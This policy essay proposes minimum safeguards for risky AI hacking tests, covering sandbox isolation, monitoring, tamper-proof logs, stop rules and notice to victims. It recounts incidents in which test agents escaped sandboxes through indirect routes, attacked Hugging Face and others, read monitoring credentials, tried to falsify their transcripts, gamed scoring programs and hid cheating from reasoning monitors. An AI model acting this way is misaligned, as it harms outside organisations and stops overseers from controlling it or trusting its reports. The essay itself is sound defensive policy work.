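### Why "no direct internet access" is too weak

OpenAI says that the tests behind the Hugging Face attack had no direct internet access, so they would have complied with a law that banned only direct access. The agents needed software packages, and OpenAI sensibly supplied these through Artifactory, an internal store, so that the agents did not have to contact public libraries. But this meant that the sandbox could be no more isolated than the store was.

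OpenAI's web cache, which gave some research workloads internet content under central controls, was another indirect route. On 26 May, agents used it to create material on Hugging Face, so a service called a cache can evidently let agents write to live websites.

A list of approved sites can create the same problem. ComplexDiscovery's *Recent AI evaluation incidents expose gaps in containment, configuration and evidence* describes a test of Kimi, a Chinese model, by the American firm Frontier Security. The network blocked most of the web, but a list of approved sites, intended for maintaining software packages, left GitHub reachable. The model downloaded the test's files from GitHub and read the answer key. This harmed nobody, but the test no longer measured the model's ability.

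Even the connection to the model can provide indirect network access. Some developers offer web search or code execution on their own servers, where the tester's network rules don't apply. METR tells testers to treat enabling such a tool as granting network access.

The testers' own rules suggest several stronger wordings.

| Wording | Would it have allowed OpenAI's July set-up? | Remaining weakness |
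|---|---|---|
| **No direct internet access** | Yes | Any service with its own connection can become a way out. |
| **No "direct or transitive" internet access**, OpenAI's new rule for high-risk work | No | It mentions only the internet, so the tester's internal systems and other runs may remain within reach. |
| **No outside connection except the model's API**, Anthropic's default for cyber tests | No | The API may include web search. |
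| **Only the destinations that the tester names**, METR's strict level | Yes, if OpenAI had named the store | The tester can name the whole internet. |

"Transitive" is the most important addition, because it covers a connection through any number of intermediate services. A statute could express the same idea in plainer words and borrow METR's approach of blocking everything that the tester hasn't listed:

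A sandbox may connect only to the model under test and to services that the tester has listed before the run. The tester may not list a service that can reach any system outside the test or that lets separate runs exchange data. A tool that the model's developer runs on its own servers counts as a service. The tester must enforce these limits from outside the sandbox, where neither the agent nor a listed service can change them. The only exception is live access under a permit.

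Under clause 2, OpenAI could have kept a software store only if it filled the store before the run, disconnected it from the internet and made it read-only for agents. The agents then couldn't have used it to get out or to leave messages. A test designed for several cooperating agents could still go ahead if they all belonged to one run.

One drawback is that an agent may need a package that nobody thought to include, and the tester would then have to add it and start again. For a test like ExploitGym, which gave agents a defined piece of software to attack, that seems a tolerable inconvenience.

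### How strict the rule should be

Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute wants far stronger separation than AI companies normally use. She told Booth that sandboxes are "notoriously insecure". Khlaaf used to audit high-risk systems such as those in nuclear power plants, where operators often air-gap equipment. She thinks the technology industry has a very different idea of what is safe. Alspach (2026) reported in *Frontier AI Testing Needs Stronger Isolation After OpenAI Hugging Face Hack* that cybersecurity experts held a similar view, saying standard network restrictions may no longer be enough for the models with the strongest hacking abilities.

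The nuclear comparison is persuasive about the quality of the barrier, but less persuasive about how widely to use it. A reactor's safety system does much the same job for decades, so its designers can work out in advance what information it needs, whereas AI tests change constantly. Irregular typically has 48 to 72 hours to complete an evaluation involving thousands of simulations. Putting an air gap around every test would probably mean fewer or slower tests.

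Peter Wildeford warns that even best practice may not be enough. An unnamed OpenAI employee gave Booth a reason: "it's impossible to patch every single thing that a creative AI can do." In Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026), Ajeya Cotra of METR, who helped review the Hugging Face attack, calls focusing only on securing test environments a "losing battle" because agents will be much more capable in six months. She wants uniformly enforced minimum standards that also address models' motivation to cheat.

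If Cotra is right, a minimum standard that contains only isolation rules will become less effective over time. This supports choosing barriers that depend little on how well the agent can hack, more than it supports weakening the rules. For example, an agent that finds a flaw in a software store can escape only if the store connects to something outside the sandbox.

AISI is mainly concerned with when to allow a connection. It now says internet access must be "actively justified rather than a default", and it wants to keep its tests realistic. Irregular also considers controlled access critical for some tests. Neither position contradicts Khlaaf's main point, since a tester can be strict about what "offline" means and still run some tests online.

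With case-by-case justification, the tester may judge its own case badly, as AISI did when it relied on a judgement made for older models. A permit should therefore apply to a named model and a named test, and expire when either changes. For the most dangerous tests, someone outside the team that wants the results should approve the permit.

### What a test loses offline

Real attackers use the internet to download tools, read about known flaws and control their attacks from rented computers. Irregular says scenarios are less realistic without this access.

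Testers can partly replace internet access with copies of web pages saved before the run. Every agent then sees the same material, which makes results easier to compare, and testers can remove pages that give away the answers. But an agent may look for a page that nobody saved. Testers can record such requests, add the pages that seem legitimate and repeat the run.

The copies have to exist before the test starts, because a service that fetches pages on request is a live connection, whatever it is called. OpenAI still lets high-risk workloads use a cached internet service for specific workflows, and allows live fetching only for other research workloads, case by case. This distinction is sound if the controls enforce it, but the events of 26 May are a reason to test whether they do.

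Testers can simulate websites that an agent needs to use as well as read. They could build a private copy of a code-sharing site with invented users, or have another AI model generate the response to everything the agent does. Anthropic used the second method to test a model that it had deliberately trained on tasks open to cheating. The model broke out of a simulated sandbox and attacked simulated third parties, so Anthropic could observe this behavior without putting anyone at risk.

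Simulations are a less reliable measure of what would happen outside. An invented user may be easier or harder to fool than a real one. Some models also recognise simulations, as GPT-6 Astra did in AISI's follow-up research, and may behave better when they do. An offline test that produces no misconduct is therefore weaker evidence than one that does.

Limited live access lies between these options and an open connection. METR describes a sandbox that can copy a project from GitHub but can't upload changes to it, so agents could still download tools. METR warns that a request to read a page can still carry information out, and that a read-only rule doesn't control what the website does in response. Read-only access to live sites should therefore need a permit too.

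Offline tests can't fully show whether an agent could find a vulnerable organisation on the real internet and break into it. Testers who want to measure this should use organisations that have agreed to take part, and let the agent connect only to them.

### Levels of isolation

A single standard for all covered tests would be too strict for office tasks or too lax for the most capable hacking models. The following levels are one way to match isolation to risk. Each includes all the requirements of the level before it.

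| Level | Which covered tests | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| **1** | Training and testing on ordinary tasks | A virtual machine or equivalent barrier, and no direct or indirect route outside the test |
| **2** | Tasks that direct the model to attack a computer system, and the first tests of any new model | Two network controls that can fail separately, and an attempt to break out before the test begins |
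| **3** | Models that have broken out of a level 2 sandbox, and tests that attack the tester's own isolation software | Separate machines with no physical link to other networks, with the model running among them |

A live-access permit would be an exception to level 2. The tester would have to name the destinations the test would connect to, have a monitor able to stop the run, and show that an offline version couldn't answer the question. Level 3 should have no such exception. OpenAI's research prototype would have moved to level 3 on 9 July, when one of its agents took over the virtual machine it was running in.

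METR's software has two features that the law could copy. A task can raise the isolation level set for its group, but can't lower it. If any of the strict level's controls is missing, the software won't start the test. A tester in a hurry therefore can't drop a control without noticing.

Level 1 would need an exception for tasks that require graphics processors, as many machine-learning tasks do. None of METR's hardened options supports these processors, so such tasks run in ordinary containers. METR suggests that testers compensate with tighter monitoring or dedicated machines. A drafter could accept dedicated machines as the equivalent barrier.

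Laboratories that handle microbes have long used a similar system. Guidance from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and the National Institutes of Health defines four biosafety levels. Level 1 is for well-understood microbes that don't consistently cause disease in healthy adults. Level 4 is for exotic microbes that pose a high risk of life-threatening disease, often with no vaccine or treatment. Staff in Level 4 laboratories wear suits with their own air supply or handle the microbes inside sealed cabinets.

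In biosafety, the safety level depends on the procedure as well as the microbe. A procedure that sprays droplets into the air may need stronger precautions than one that doesn't. Similarly, the same model may need level 2 for a hacking exercise but only level 1 for a spreadsheet task.

But the comparison fails in several ways. Researchers usually know roughly how dangerous a microbe is before they choose a level, while AI testers run a capability test to find out how dangerous a model is. Laboratories have a similar problem with unidentified samples, which they handle cautiously until they know more. The table therefore puts the first tests of a new model at level 2.

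An AI agent can also look for flaws in its containment, which a microbe can't do. An air filter that traps particles of a certain size works on any microbe of that size, and engineers can measure how well. A software barrier can pass every inspection and still fail when an agent finds a flaw in it. A one-time certification would therefore mean much less for an AI test facility than for a microbiology laboratory.

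The people at risk are different too. A laboratory leak threatens the staff first, which gives them a personal reason to follow the rules, while AI testers face little danger from an agent that attacks a stranger.

Finally, disconnecting an agent can change what it is able to do, whereas sealing a laboratory seldom changes a microbe's abilities. A test on the live internet is more like a field trial of a genetically modified crop. EU law regulates the deliberate release of genetically modified organisms separately from contained work, and the live-access permit follows the same reasoning.

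### Checks before a run

The simplest check is to compare the environment with its description. Anthropic and Irregular both believed that their machines were offline. Irregular now plans to document each test's set-up and agree on it with the customer, which should prevent some misunderstandings. But someone can still connect the machines wrongly after both parties sign an accurate plan, so a tester should also try to reach outside networks from inside the environment.

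To test the isolation, the tester can run a program inside the sandbox that tries to contact a public website, the tester's internal systems and another run. Every attempt should fail. The tester must then repeat these attempts from each service on the approved list, since an indirect route would begin there. METR advises its users to launch one small run before scaling up and to check what the sandbox can reach.

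Checks need to be repeated throughout a project. According to OpenAI, security gaps can result from several seemingly unrelated changes over days or weeks. Irregular points out that people constantly register new web addresses, so an invented company's name may come to match a real one after the tester first checks it. An automated check before every batch of runs would address both problems with little effort.

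Human engineers may overlook ways out of a sandbox that an agent would find, so Anthropic asks its external evaluators to test the sandbox with the model they are evaluating. The model first examines the sandbox's configuration and then tries to escape, under close supervision, without internet access and ideally inside another sandbox. It has instructions to stop and report if it succeeds. This seems like a good way to find weaknesses, but it probably can't show reliably that none exist, because agents in the 2026 incidents often misbehaved only after many hours, and a model might not report what it found.

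The tester should also check the prompt. Anthropic's prompts had wrongly described the machines as offline. It now recommends an instruction, such as "You should not access the internet", because an instruction stays valid even if someone has left a connection open. Prompts should also list the permitted targets and actions. OpenAI reports that AISI's prompt listed the networks that agents were allowed to attack and several systems that they weren't, but didn't specify how they could use the open internet.

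The last check is whether the agent can complete the task as intended. For most exercises, the tester can run a known solution in the finished environment, which catches missing files, unreachable targets and faulty prompts. AISI is adding such checks.

Some tasks have no known solution, including many in ExploitGym. Banning every task without a proven solution would eliminate some of the best tests of new abilities. The floor could instead require the tester to warn the agent that the task may be impossible and let it stop and say so without penalty. It is uncertain whether agents would use that option.

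Anthropic's experience suggests that developers can check tasks on a large scale, but imperfectly. In April 2026 it froze changes to its training environments for about a month and flagged more than 10% of those in use for problems including broken tasks and opportunities to cheat. It put the flagged environments back only after repairs. But human reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings from an automated system, and some faulty environments stayed in training.

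### What testers have already changed

OpenAI introduced some of these measures on 20 July, the day it linked its agents to the Hugging Face attack. It required a small virtual machine for every workload in the affected research environment and initially blocked all outbound connections. It later removed Artifactory from that environment. This shows that a large developer can impose strict isolation quickly in an emergency. It is weaker evidence that research can continue normally under such rules, since OpenAI had also stopped the tests.

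By 31 August, Anthropic had resumed both internal and external cyber tests. Its defaults are a hardened sandbox, no internet access and a configuration check before each evaluation. It asks every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to the same practices. For tests that need internet access, it works with the evaluator to decide whether they can reliably detect and stop an agent that goes beyond the test's limits.

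AISI took longer, about two months. It first tightened internet access, added live monitoring and reassessed its test designs. The National Cyber Security Centre, Britain's public authority on computer security, helped with this work, but a small evaluator couldn't count on that kind of help.

These accounts come from the testers themselves, and none shows how well the new barriers hold against the newest models. They do show that testing can continue with an offline default, virtual machines and checks before a run. There is much less evidence for physical separation, which is a reason to require it only at level 3.

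### Which incidents isolation would have prevented

Isolation alone would almost certainly have prevented the three incidents that Anthropic disclosed in July. The models used an internet connection left open by mistake, so even a weak rule against internet access would have been enough if someone had tested the connection first.

In **OpenAI's** case, a rule that banned only direct access would have changed nothing. One that also banned indirect routes would probably have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, because agents that took over a disconnected software store would still have had no way out. Separating the runs would also have kept the agents from using their message board. Some doubt remains because the agents also broke through other software barriers. On 19 July they got out of a container, took full control of the machine beneath it and moved through connected systems. A physical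 air gap would have removed most of that doubt.

AISI's incident is the hardest to attribute to poor isolation, since the sandbox worked as AISI had designed it. An offline default would have stopped the agents from reaching anyone, but AISI wanted internet access and would probably have applied for an exception. An exception limited to downloads from named sites would have blocked the malicious contribution on GitHub and the messages to strangers, while one for open access would have allowed both.

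## Requirements for monitoring, logging and stopping a test

In each of the three main cases of 2026, the tester took far longer to notice trouble than to stop it. The table uses dates published by OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI, with exact times in UTC.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic, incidents disclosed in July | AISI |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First outside contact** | 8 July, 00:06 | April, for the earliest | 25 July |
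| **First alert after that contact** | 19 July, 12:03 | 23 July, from a search of old transcripts | Morning of 28 July |
| **Shutdown** | Began on 19 July at 17:37 | 23 July | 28 July, within an hour of the alert |
| **Notice to those affected** | Hugging Face on 20 July, some other account owners later | 27 July, though one of the three organisations was still out of reach on 30 July | Before the public report in early August |
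| **Time from contact to alert** | 11.5 days | About three months | About three days |

OpenAI was also slow to stop its agents. Its responders began ending the runs five and a half hours after the alert. In that time, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the sensors of OpenAI's security monitoring tool, and took control of a machine outside their containers. OpenAI had blocked all new launches of the test by 20 July, but it was still finding and shutting down versions of the model family on 29 July.

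The day of the week may also have mattered. OpenAI's alerts on 27 June, 5 July and 19 July fell on weekends, and AISI's agents began misbehaving on a Saturday, but nobody noticed until Tuesday. The attack on Hugging Face also ran over a weekend. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company has since improved its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day. A legal minimum should require the same of testers whose agents run at night and on weekends.

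### What testers can watch

**Network traffic** shows which systems a test contacts and how much data leaves it. AISI caught its agents when its general security monitoring flagged data leaving a test machine through an anonymity network. But the agents were allowed to use the internet, so much of their earlier traffic probably looked like ordinary browsing and downloading.

The monitor can be much stricter in an offline test, because even a failed attempt to reach the outside is informative. On 6 July, OpenAI's rebuilt software store rejected three attempts to reach outside addresses, about 35 hours before an attempt succeeded. An alert on rejected connections might have given staff more than a day's warning. Ordinary programs often try to check for updates, so the tester would have to list harmless attempts beforehand to avoid false alarms.

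Monitoring only the sandbox's traffic can also mislead the tester. When an agent uses an indirect route, the sandbox appears to contact only an approved internal service, so the tester also has to monitor traffic leaving that service.

Sensors on the host machine can detect new administrator accounts, unexpected programs and changes in privileges. A related signal, unusual requests made under the software store's cloud identities, triggered OpenAI's alert on 19 July. Two agents had separately taken full control of the virtual machines around their sandboxes on 9 July, and OpenAI is now adding host sensors to detect such takeovers. These sensors would have been much less useful to Anthropic or AISI, whose agents attacked other people's systems without breaking out of their own. An agent that controls the host may also be able to stop the sensors from reporting, so they should send their readings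 to a separate system that raises an alert if the readings stop.

A monitor can also check **the model's actions**, meaning the commands it issues and the tools it calls. OpenAI's products can use a second model to review risky actions before they take effect. When OpenAI later tested this reviewer on a set of runs from the July incident, the reviewer flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run. These experiments were preliminary and used an incident OpenAI already knew about, but they suggest that OpenAI had a useful safeguard available and left it out of the test.

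In a hacking test, a monitor that looks only for dangerous behaviour will flag the behaviour the tester wants to measure. OpenAI says its production filters would have flagged the agents' answers to ExploitGym as unsafe. A more useful monitor would compare each action with a list of permitted targets, so it could let an agent attack the assigned program and block the same attack on Hugging Face. It would still have difficulty detecting actions that look innocent on their own, such as posting a friendly comment from a second account.

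### Reading the model's reasoning

Most advanced models write out their reasoning as they work, and a second model can read it for signs of trouble. Before July, OpenAI used this kind of monitoring mainly on its staff's coding agents, and much less on research tests. It has since expanded the system, and says the expanded version would have caught the early activity and paged its security team "more than a day before models breached Hugging Face systems".

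That claim is plausible because the agents often stated openly what they were doing. OpenAI found them "highly explicit" about their attempts to deceive the scoring program. There was similar evidence in AISI's most serious case, where a diagram from AISI's technical report, reproduced by Willison (2026), summarises the agent's plan to delay a comment from its second account so that it would look like independent feedback. That plan would have left a monitor little doubt about what the agent was doing.

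But OpenAI made the claim after studying the incident, and it says hindsight has improved its ability to find this type of behaviour. A monitor will usually do better on a case its designers have studied than on a new one. "More than a day" may also have been too late for some victims. Agents broke into a Modal customer's application 44 hours before they first extracted confidential data from Hugging Face's production systems early on 11 July.

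A more basic problem is that a model may take a shortcut, such as copying an answer, without mentioning it in its reasoning. Google found evidence of this in a small training run that had put pressure on the model's written reasoning (*Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report*, 2026, quoted in Cheng, *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, 2026). During training, signs of cheating in the model's solutions rose by 26%, while the vocabulary of cheating in its reasoning fell by 61%. The share of cheats that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

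In a comparable run that hid the reasoning from the training process, the model kept mentioning its cheats at about the same rate. This is good evidence that training pressure on the reasoning caused the model to stop mentioning them in the other run.

The run was small and not part of any production model. Even at the end, the model mentioned nearly two-thirds of its cheats, so a monitor reading a long run would probably still find some. But a tester who reads only the reasoning can't tell a model that has stopped cheating from one that has stopped mentioning it. Models also differ in how well they can control what they write. Cheng reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro scores higher on a test of this ability than all current models, and that nobody knew this at its release because the test didn't yet exist.

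An agent's reasoning can also be sincere but wrong. Järviniemi and colleagues note that Mythos 5 called the real people it was attacking "personas". In Anthropic's case, it had similarly mistaken the automated scanners that installed its malicious package for scripted actors in the exercise. A monitor looking for an admission of harm would have found the agent describing its actions as part of a game.

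The minimum safeguards should require at least two kinds of real-time monitoring, one of which doesn't depend on anything the model writes. For a hacking test, the best pair is probably network traffic and the model's actions, with its reasoning as a third source. The developer should also have to disclose whether training rewarded or penalised the text of the model's reasoning. External evaluators need to know this, and they may need the developer's help to monitor the reasoning at all, since developers often show outsiders only a summary.

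### When responders let the test continue

The alert of 27 June shows that detection alone is not enough. OpenAI's responders correctly traced it to an ExploitGym test, in which agents were using the software store as a way into other parts of the network, but the on-call staff advised that the test didn't have to stop.

By then agents had held administrator control of the store for about half a day, and they kept it until OpenAI took the store offline on 5 July. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents didn't see the significance of the message board at the time. The people who decided to continue seem to have had no clear rule about when to stop, and they may have seen agents probing a network as normal in a hacking test.

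A mandatory minimum can change that default. Testers should stop an agent that has crossed the boundary of its test, and anyone who wants it to continue should have to justify that in writing. Someone who doesn't need the results should approve the decision, because a team with a deadline has a reason to decide that an alert is harmless.

The difficulty is the number of alerts. Anthropic's later, wider scan of its transcripts flagged roughly 1.9% of them. At that rate, 10,000 runs would produce about 190 flags. No team could investigate each one within minutes, and a team that tried would soon stop taking the flags seriously. A live monitor could be more selective, since that scan was a first filter for a later review, but the minimum safeguards still need to separate events that must stop a run from those that only need review.

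### OpenAI's 30-minute rule

OpenAI's new procedure is the most specific that any of the three testers has published. The company aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of monitoring detecting concerning activity. The most severe alerts page someone at any hour, and that person can end the experiment. If the teams on call can't conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. It is also building a system to end a test if nobody answers.

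On 19 July, this procedure would have paused the test well before agents read the 956 secrets at 14:43 and took over the machine outside their containers at 15:59. The alert came at 12:03, so even if notifying staff and investigating had each taken the full 30 minutes, the pause would have come by 13:03.

The rule should also have changed the result on 27 June. The alert was real, so nobody could have dismissed it as false, and the rule would have required a pause. The rule's best feature is that uncertainty leads to a pause, so staff don't have to prove that something terrible is happening.

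Thirty minutes is still a long time to respond once an agent has reached an outsider. On 11 July, agents posted Hugging Face's production credentials to their message board 26 minutes after they first got data out of its systems. A responder who took the full thirty minutes would have stopped the runs only after hundreds of other agents could see the credentials. For events like this, software should stop the run before people investigate.

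The rule is also OpenAI's own, so OpenAI can relax it. A statutory version could look like this:

| Event | Required response | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| An agent contacts an unlisted outside system, or controls a machine outside its sandbox | Software stops the run and every other run that shares a service with it | At once |
| Any other serious alert | A named person acknowledges it; if nobody does, software stops the run | 10 minutes |
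| A serious alert that nobody has shown to be false | The person on call pauses the run | 30 minutes after the alert |
| Restart after a stop | Someone outside the test team approves it, once the tester has found the cause and checked the repair | No deadline |

The ten-minute limit is a judgement, and a regulator could change it as monitoring improves. It is short because pausing a test usually causes little disruption. A tester can often save the state of a virtual machine and resume later, although a test that measures speed might have to start again.

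Stopping the related runs matters because agents leave behind material that other agents can use. On 19 July, agents using a different internal model found material from the earlier attack and used it to regain administrator access to the software store. The next day, responders removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created and disabled 311 storage areas that agents had used for messages. Ending only the run named in the alert would have left those accounts and storage areas in place.

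The restart rule responds to an incident in early July. OpenAI resumed its cyber tests two days after taking the compromised store offline, and agents were back on the internet by the next day. The rule would have required OpenAI to run a check from inside the environment, of the kind the isolation rules require, before resuming.

**Anyone assigned to watch a run should be able to stop it** without asking permission, and the tester shouldn't penalise them for a false alarm raised in good faith. When an external evaluator runs the test, the evaluator and the developer each need their own way to stop it. The evaluator can shut down the machines, and the developer can cut off access to the model. Neither should need the other's consent, because they may disagree about what is happening. AISI used both methods in July, when it ended the runs and disabled its staff's access to the most capable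 models.

### What the log should contain

Anthropic could find its incidents only because it had kept its transcripts. It found the first three within about a day of starting to search them. Without the transcripts, the organisations involved might never have learned that someone had been in their systems.

The same transcripts had gone unread for up to three months, so a duty to keep records isn't enough. Anthropic accepts that it and Irregular could have reviewed the transcripts or network logs more thoroughly, and that watching the logs in real time would have helped to reveal the problem sooner. The mandatory minimum should include an automated scan of every transcript soon after the run ends, perhaps within a day, to catch what live monitoring missed. *Cyber-Capable AI Agents* similarly proposes that records be good enough for a tester to identify a violation promptly during the run.

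For each covered test, the log should hold:

- the exact version of the model, its instructions and tools, and a list of the safeguards that the tester removed
- every action the model took and every response it received, with the time
- the model's written reasoning, in full where the tester has it
- every attempted network connection, including those that failed
- events on the host machine and in any service that the runs shared
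- every alert, who received it, what they decided and why

The last item would have helped to explain the events of 27 June. OpenAI's account includes the on-call staff's advice, but a regulator would also want to know what the staff had been told and whether anyone disagreed.

Accurate timestamps are also worth requiring. Wijk and colleagues had to reconstruct the times of the agents' messages and warn that these may contain small errors. Using a common clock for all systems would have made the reconstruction unnecessary, and it takes almost no effort.

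A tester can't rely on outsiders to keep the logs it is missing. skybrian-links' *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face* quotes Hugging Face as saying that it reconstructed the attack from the agent's logs on a code sandbox. If those logs had been deleted, Hugging Face would have known far less about what the agents did.

### How long to keep it

The EU's AI Act requires companies to keep the automatic logs of high-risk systems for at least six months. That would be too short for risky AI tests. Anthropic's fourth incident took place in January and was discovered in August, so under a six-month rule the company could lawfully have deleted the evidence by then.

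Requiring testers to keep logs for two years would leave a reasonable margin. It would also match the time that American computer misuse law generally gives victims to sue. The main objection is the cost of storage, since a large developer produces hundreds of millions of transcripts. But text compresses well, and the largest records are usually copies of raw network traffic. The rules could let testers delete those copies after 90 days if they keep a summary of each connection. Once a tester suspects an incident, it should have to keep everything until the investigation ends.

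### Protecting the log from the agent

OpenAI's agents wanted to change their records because they believed the scoring program would read them. Wijk and colleagues found that at least 20% of the agents they studied showed a clear interest in tampering with their transcripts, and that about 7% of the transcripts contained falsified actions. By 13 July the agents still hadn't found a way to alter existing entries.

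OpenAI gives a more reassuring account, saying that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders or monitors ultimately see. The two accounts may refer to different records, since the outside reviewers worked from transcripts OpenAI gave them. Either way, a tester shouldn't rely on a single record that the agent has any part in producing.

The first protection is to keep the log out of the agent's reach. A program outside the sandbox should record each action as it happens and send a copy to a separate system that accepts new entries but doesn't let anyone change old ones. Neither the agent nor any service it can reach should hold a password for that system. This rule needs to be explicit because, on 19 July, agents read the credentials for OpenAI's monitoring sensors.

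A second protection makes later changes visible. The logging system computes a fingerprint for each entry, a short code that changes completely if the text changes at all. Each fingerprint also depends on the one before it:

*hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁, eᵢ)*

Here *eᵢ* is the new entry, *hᵢ₋₁* is the previous fingerprint and *H* is the function that produces the fingerprint. If someone edits entry 500, its fingerprint and all later ones no longer match. A person who controls the whole log could recalculate every fingerprint from that point, so the tester should send the latest one to an outside body each day. Sharing the fingerprint reveals nothing useful about the log's contents.

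This method proves that nobody has changed an entry since it was written, but not that the entry was true. To check that, the tester has to compare records made in different places. If the transcript shows that an agent read a file but the host machine recorded an outgoing connection, someone should find out why. Giving a regulator access to these records without exposing trade secrets is a separate problem.

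### Personal data in the log

A complete log of an attack will contain other people's information. Anthropic's transcripts included material from a real company's database, and AISI's agent had researched maintainers as targets for pressure. Keeping all this information for two years would prolong the harm, but deleting it immediately could destroy evidence of what the agent took.

A workable compromise is to keep two copies. The original stays encrypted, only a few named people can open it, and each access is logged. Everyone else uses a copy in which software has replaced names, addresses and passwords with labels. For example, the published diagram that Willison reproduces labels one outsider "PERSON_C". Automatic masking misses some of these details, so a person should check any transcript before it leaves the company.

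Stolen data needs stricter treatment than incidental names. The tester should tell the victim what data it holds, and delete that data once the victim and any investigators have what they need. The tester can keep a description and a digital fingerprint of the data, which would be enough to identify a copy if one turned up elsewhere.

Analysis can also spread the data further. Hugging Face wanted to study the attack with leading commercial models, but their safety filters blocked requests that contained real attack commands. It instead ran an open-weight model, one that anyone can download, on its own machines, which also kept the stolen credentials inside the company. Testers should set up such a model in advance, because looking for one during an incident will delay the investigation.

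### Telling the people affected

Current laws mostly require reporting to governments, so minimum safeguards need a separate rule for notifying victims. Prompt notice matters because stolen passwords remain useful until someone changes them. When OpenAI asked Hugging Face about credentials on 20 July, Hugging Face had already replaced two of them, but the organisations in Anthropic's case hadn't known they needed to replace theirs.

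Past incidents suggest how quickly testers can notify affected parties. OpenAI told Hugging Face on the day it found evidence of a connection. Anthropic identified its incidents on a Friday and contacted the victims the following Monday. AISI told GitHub before publishing its report, about a week after the alert. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler notes that GitHub suspended the agent's account and worked with AISI to notify the affected users.

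A 24-hour deadline therefore seems demanding but realistic. The 24 hours should start when the tester has good reason to believe that one of its agents has harmed a third party, under the same definition of harm that determines which tests the floor covers. That definition would exclude most of the roughly 9,000 systems that one of Anthropic's models scanned, which would avoid thousands of needless warnings.

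The argument for waiting is that early accounts can contain mistakes, as OpenAI's did. In its public notice of 21 July, OpenAI (2026) said that the agents had meant to steal the test's solutions from Hugging Face. Outside reviewers later concluded that most of the agents were trying to learn how the scoring program worked. The notice also called the stronger model "pre-release". A week later, OpenAI corrected this, explaining that it had never meant to release the model, and disclosed that agents had used accounts on four other services.

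None of these corrections would have changed what Hugging Face had to do on the first day. It needed to know immediately which systems and credentials were involved, but not the agents' motives. The late discovery of the other accounts is more serious, but it is a reason to send further notices as more victims are identified. Delaying the first notice would only have made Hugging Face wait too.

European data protection law already handles this tension sensibly. A company normally has 72 hours to report a personal data breach to the regulator, and if it doesn't yet have all the facts, it can supply them in stages. A floor could adopt the same approach with a shorter first deadline:

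Within 24 hours, the tester must tell the third party which of its systems or accounts an agent reached, when, what the agent appears to have taken or changed, and whom to contact at any hour. If the tester can't reach the third party in that time, it must tell the company that hosts the affected system, or the national cybersecurity agency. The notice must separate what the tester has confirmed from what it suspects, but need not explain why the agent acted. The tester must send an update within 72 hours of the first notice, and must correct any serious mistake as soon as it finds one.

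A tester has little reason to delay notice of a breach for the sake of a police investigation. Ordinary breach laws sometimes let a company delay so that police can pursue the attacker without alerting them, but here the attacker is the tester's own agent, which the tester has already stopped. Prompt notice could also save investigators some work. The Decoder reports that Hugging Face had contacted the FBI before OpenAI realised its own models were responsible.

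Clause 4 is for cases like the third organisation, which Anthropic was still trying to reach three days after its first attempt. It also suits people who have only an account on someone else's platform, because the platform usually has their contact details and the tester doesn't.

Victims sometimes notice an intrusion before the tester does, and they need a way to find the tester. According to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, the agents' last recorded action came on 13 July, after Hugging Face's security team cut off network access. OpenAI's runs continued for another six days. On 16 July, Hugging Face published a description of an attack by an autonomous agent that seemed to use software built for security research. OpenAI got in touch the next day, but only to ask about its own data. When the two companies compared evidence on 20 July, Hugging Face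 said the address of OpenAI's software store had appeared in its investigation.

Minimum safeguards could require testers to publish a contact point that is staffed around the clock, and to search their own logs within a day of any credible report of an attack by an unidentified AI agent. OpenAI might then have found the connection three days earlier. The public could also use the contact point to warn testers during a run. In AISI's case, a member of the public warned on GitHub that the agent's code was malware while the run was still going, and the only reply came from the agent, which denied it.

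## Checking compliance without exposing company secrets

How much an inspection exposes depends on which safeguard the inspector is checking. An inspector can find out whether a test environment is offline without learning how the developer trained its model, but one who reads the transcript of a hacking test learns what the model can do.

### What a developer protects and what an inspector needs

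Developers have good reasons to keep some things secret. Anyone who copies a model's weights has the model and can strip out its safeguards. Details of training methods could help a rival catch up. If test questions leak, later models may learn the answers in training, which ruins the test. Knowledge of unreleased capabilities is useful to competitors and criminals, and details of the company's security layout would help intruders. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives similar reasons for not publishing everything: some safety information could help malicious actors, and some, "like compute or training information", is commercially sensitive.

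An inspector doesn't need most of this information. Arnold and Llerena list the questions they think an investigator should have asked after the Hugging Face breach. These include what features the sandbox had, how long detection took, whether similar incidents had happened before and how quickly OpenAI warned those affected. A developer can answer these questions with dates and a description of the set-up. Answers to their questions about prompts and incentives are more likely to reveal the developer's secrets.

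| Secret | Checking isolation | Checking monitoring | Reading transcripts |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Model weights** | Not needed | Not needed | Not needed |
| **Training methods** | Not needed | Only whether training rewarded or penalised the model's written reasoning | The reasoning may give hints |
| **Test questions** | Not needed | Only the list of permitted targets | Exposed |
| **Unreleased capabilities** | Not needed | Alerts give some indication | Exposed |
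| **Security layout** | Connections and approved services | What raises an alert, and who responds | Exposed if the agent explored the tester's systems |

OpenAI's own choices support this division. Its technical report describes the isolation of its research environment fairly openly. OpenAI explains there that the network rules varied by workload, so some had no internet access or tools while others had limited use of a browser or software packages. (An inspector who checked one environment would therefore have learned little about the rest.)

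OpenAI was much more protective of the transcripts. Wijk and colleagues included more than 100 excerpts of the agents' raw reasoning in their private report to the company, but OpenAI let them publish only 30, and they had to paraphrase others. OpenAI also removed figures such as the size of some agents' budgets, and some context on how it had trained and used the research prototype.

### Six ways to check

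**A signed statement** is the cheapest method. A named officer declares before a test that the environment meets the minimum safeguards, and confirms afterwards that it did. American executives have certified their companies' financial reports this way since the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. The signature establishes who is responsible and gives that person a reason to ask questions before signing, especially if a false statement carries a penalty.

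An officer's signature doesn't establish that a statement is true. Anthropic and Irregular could both have signed statements in good faith that their machines were offline. The officer should therefore have to attach evidence, such as the result of a connection check.

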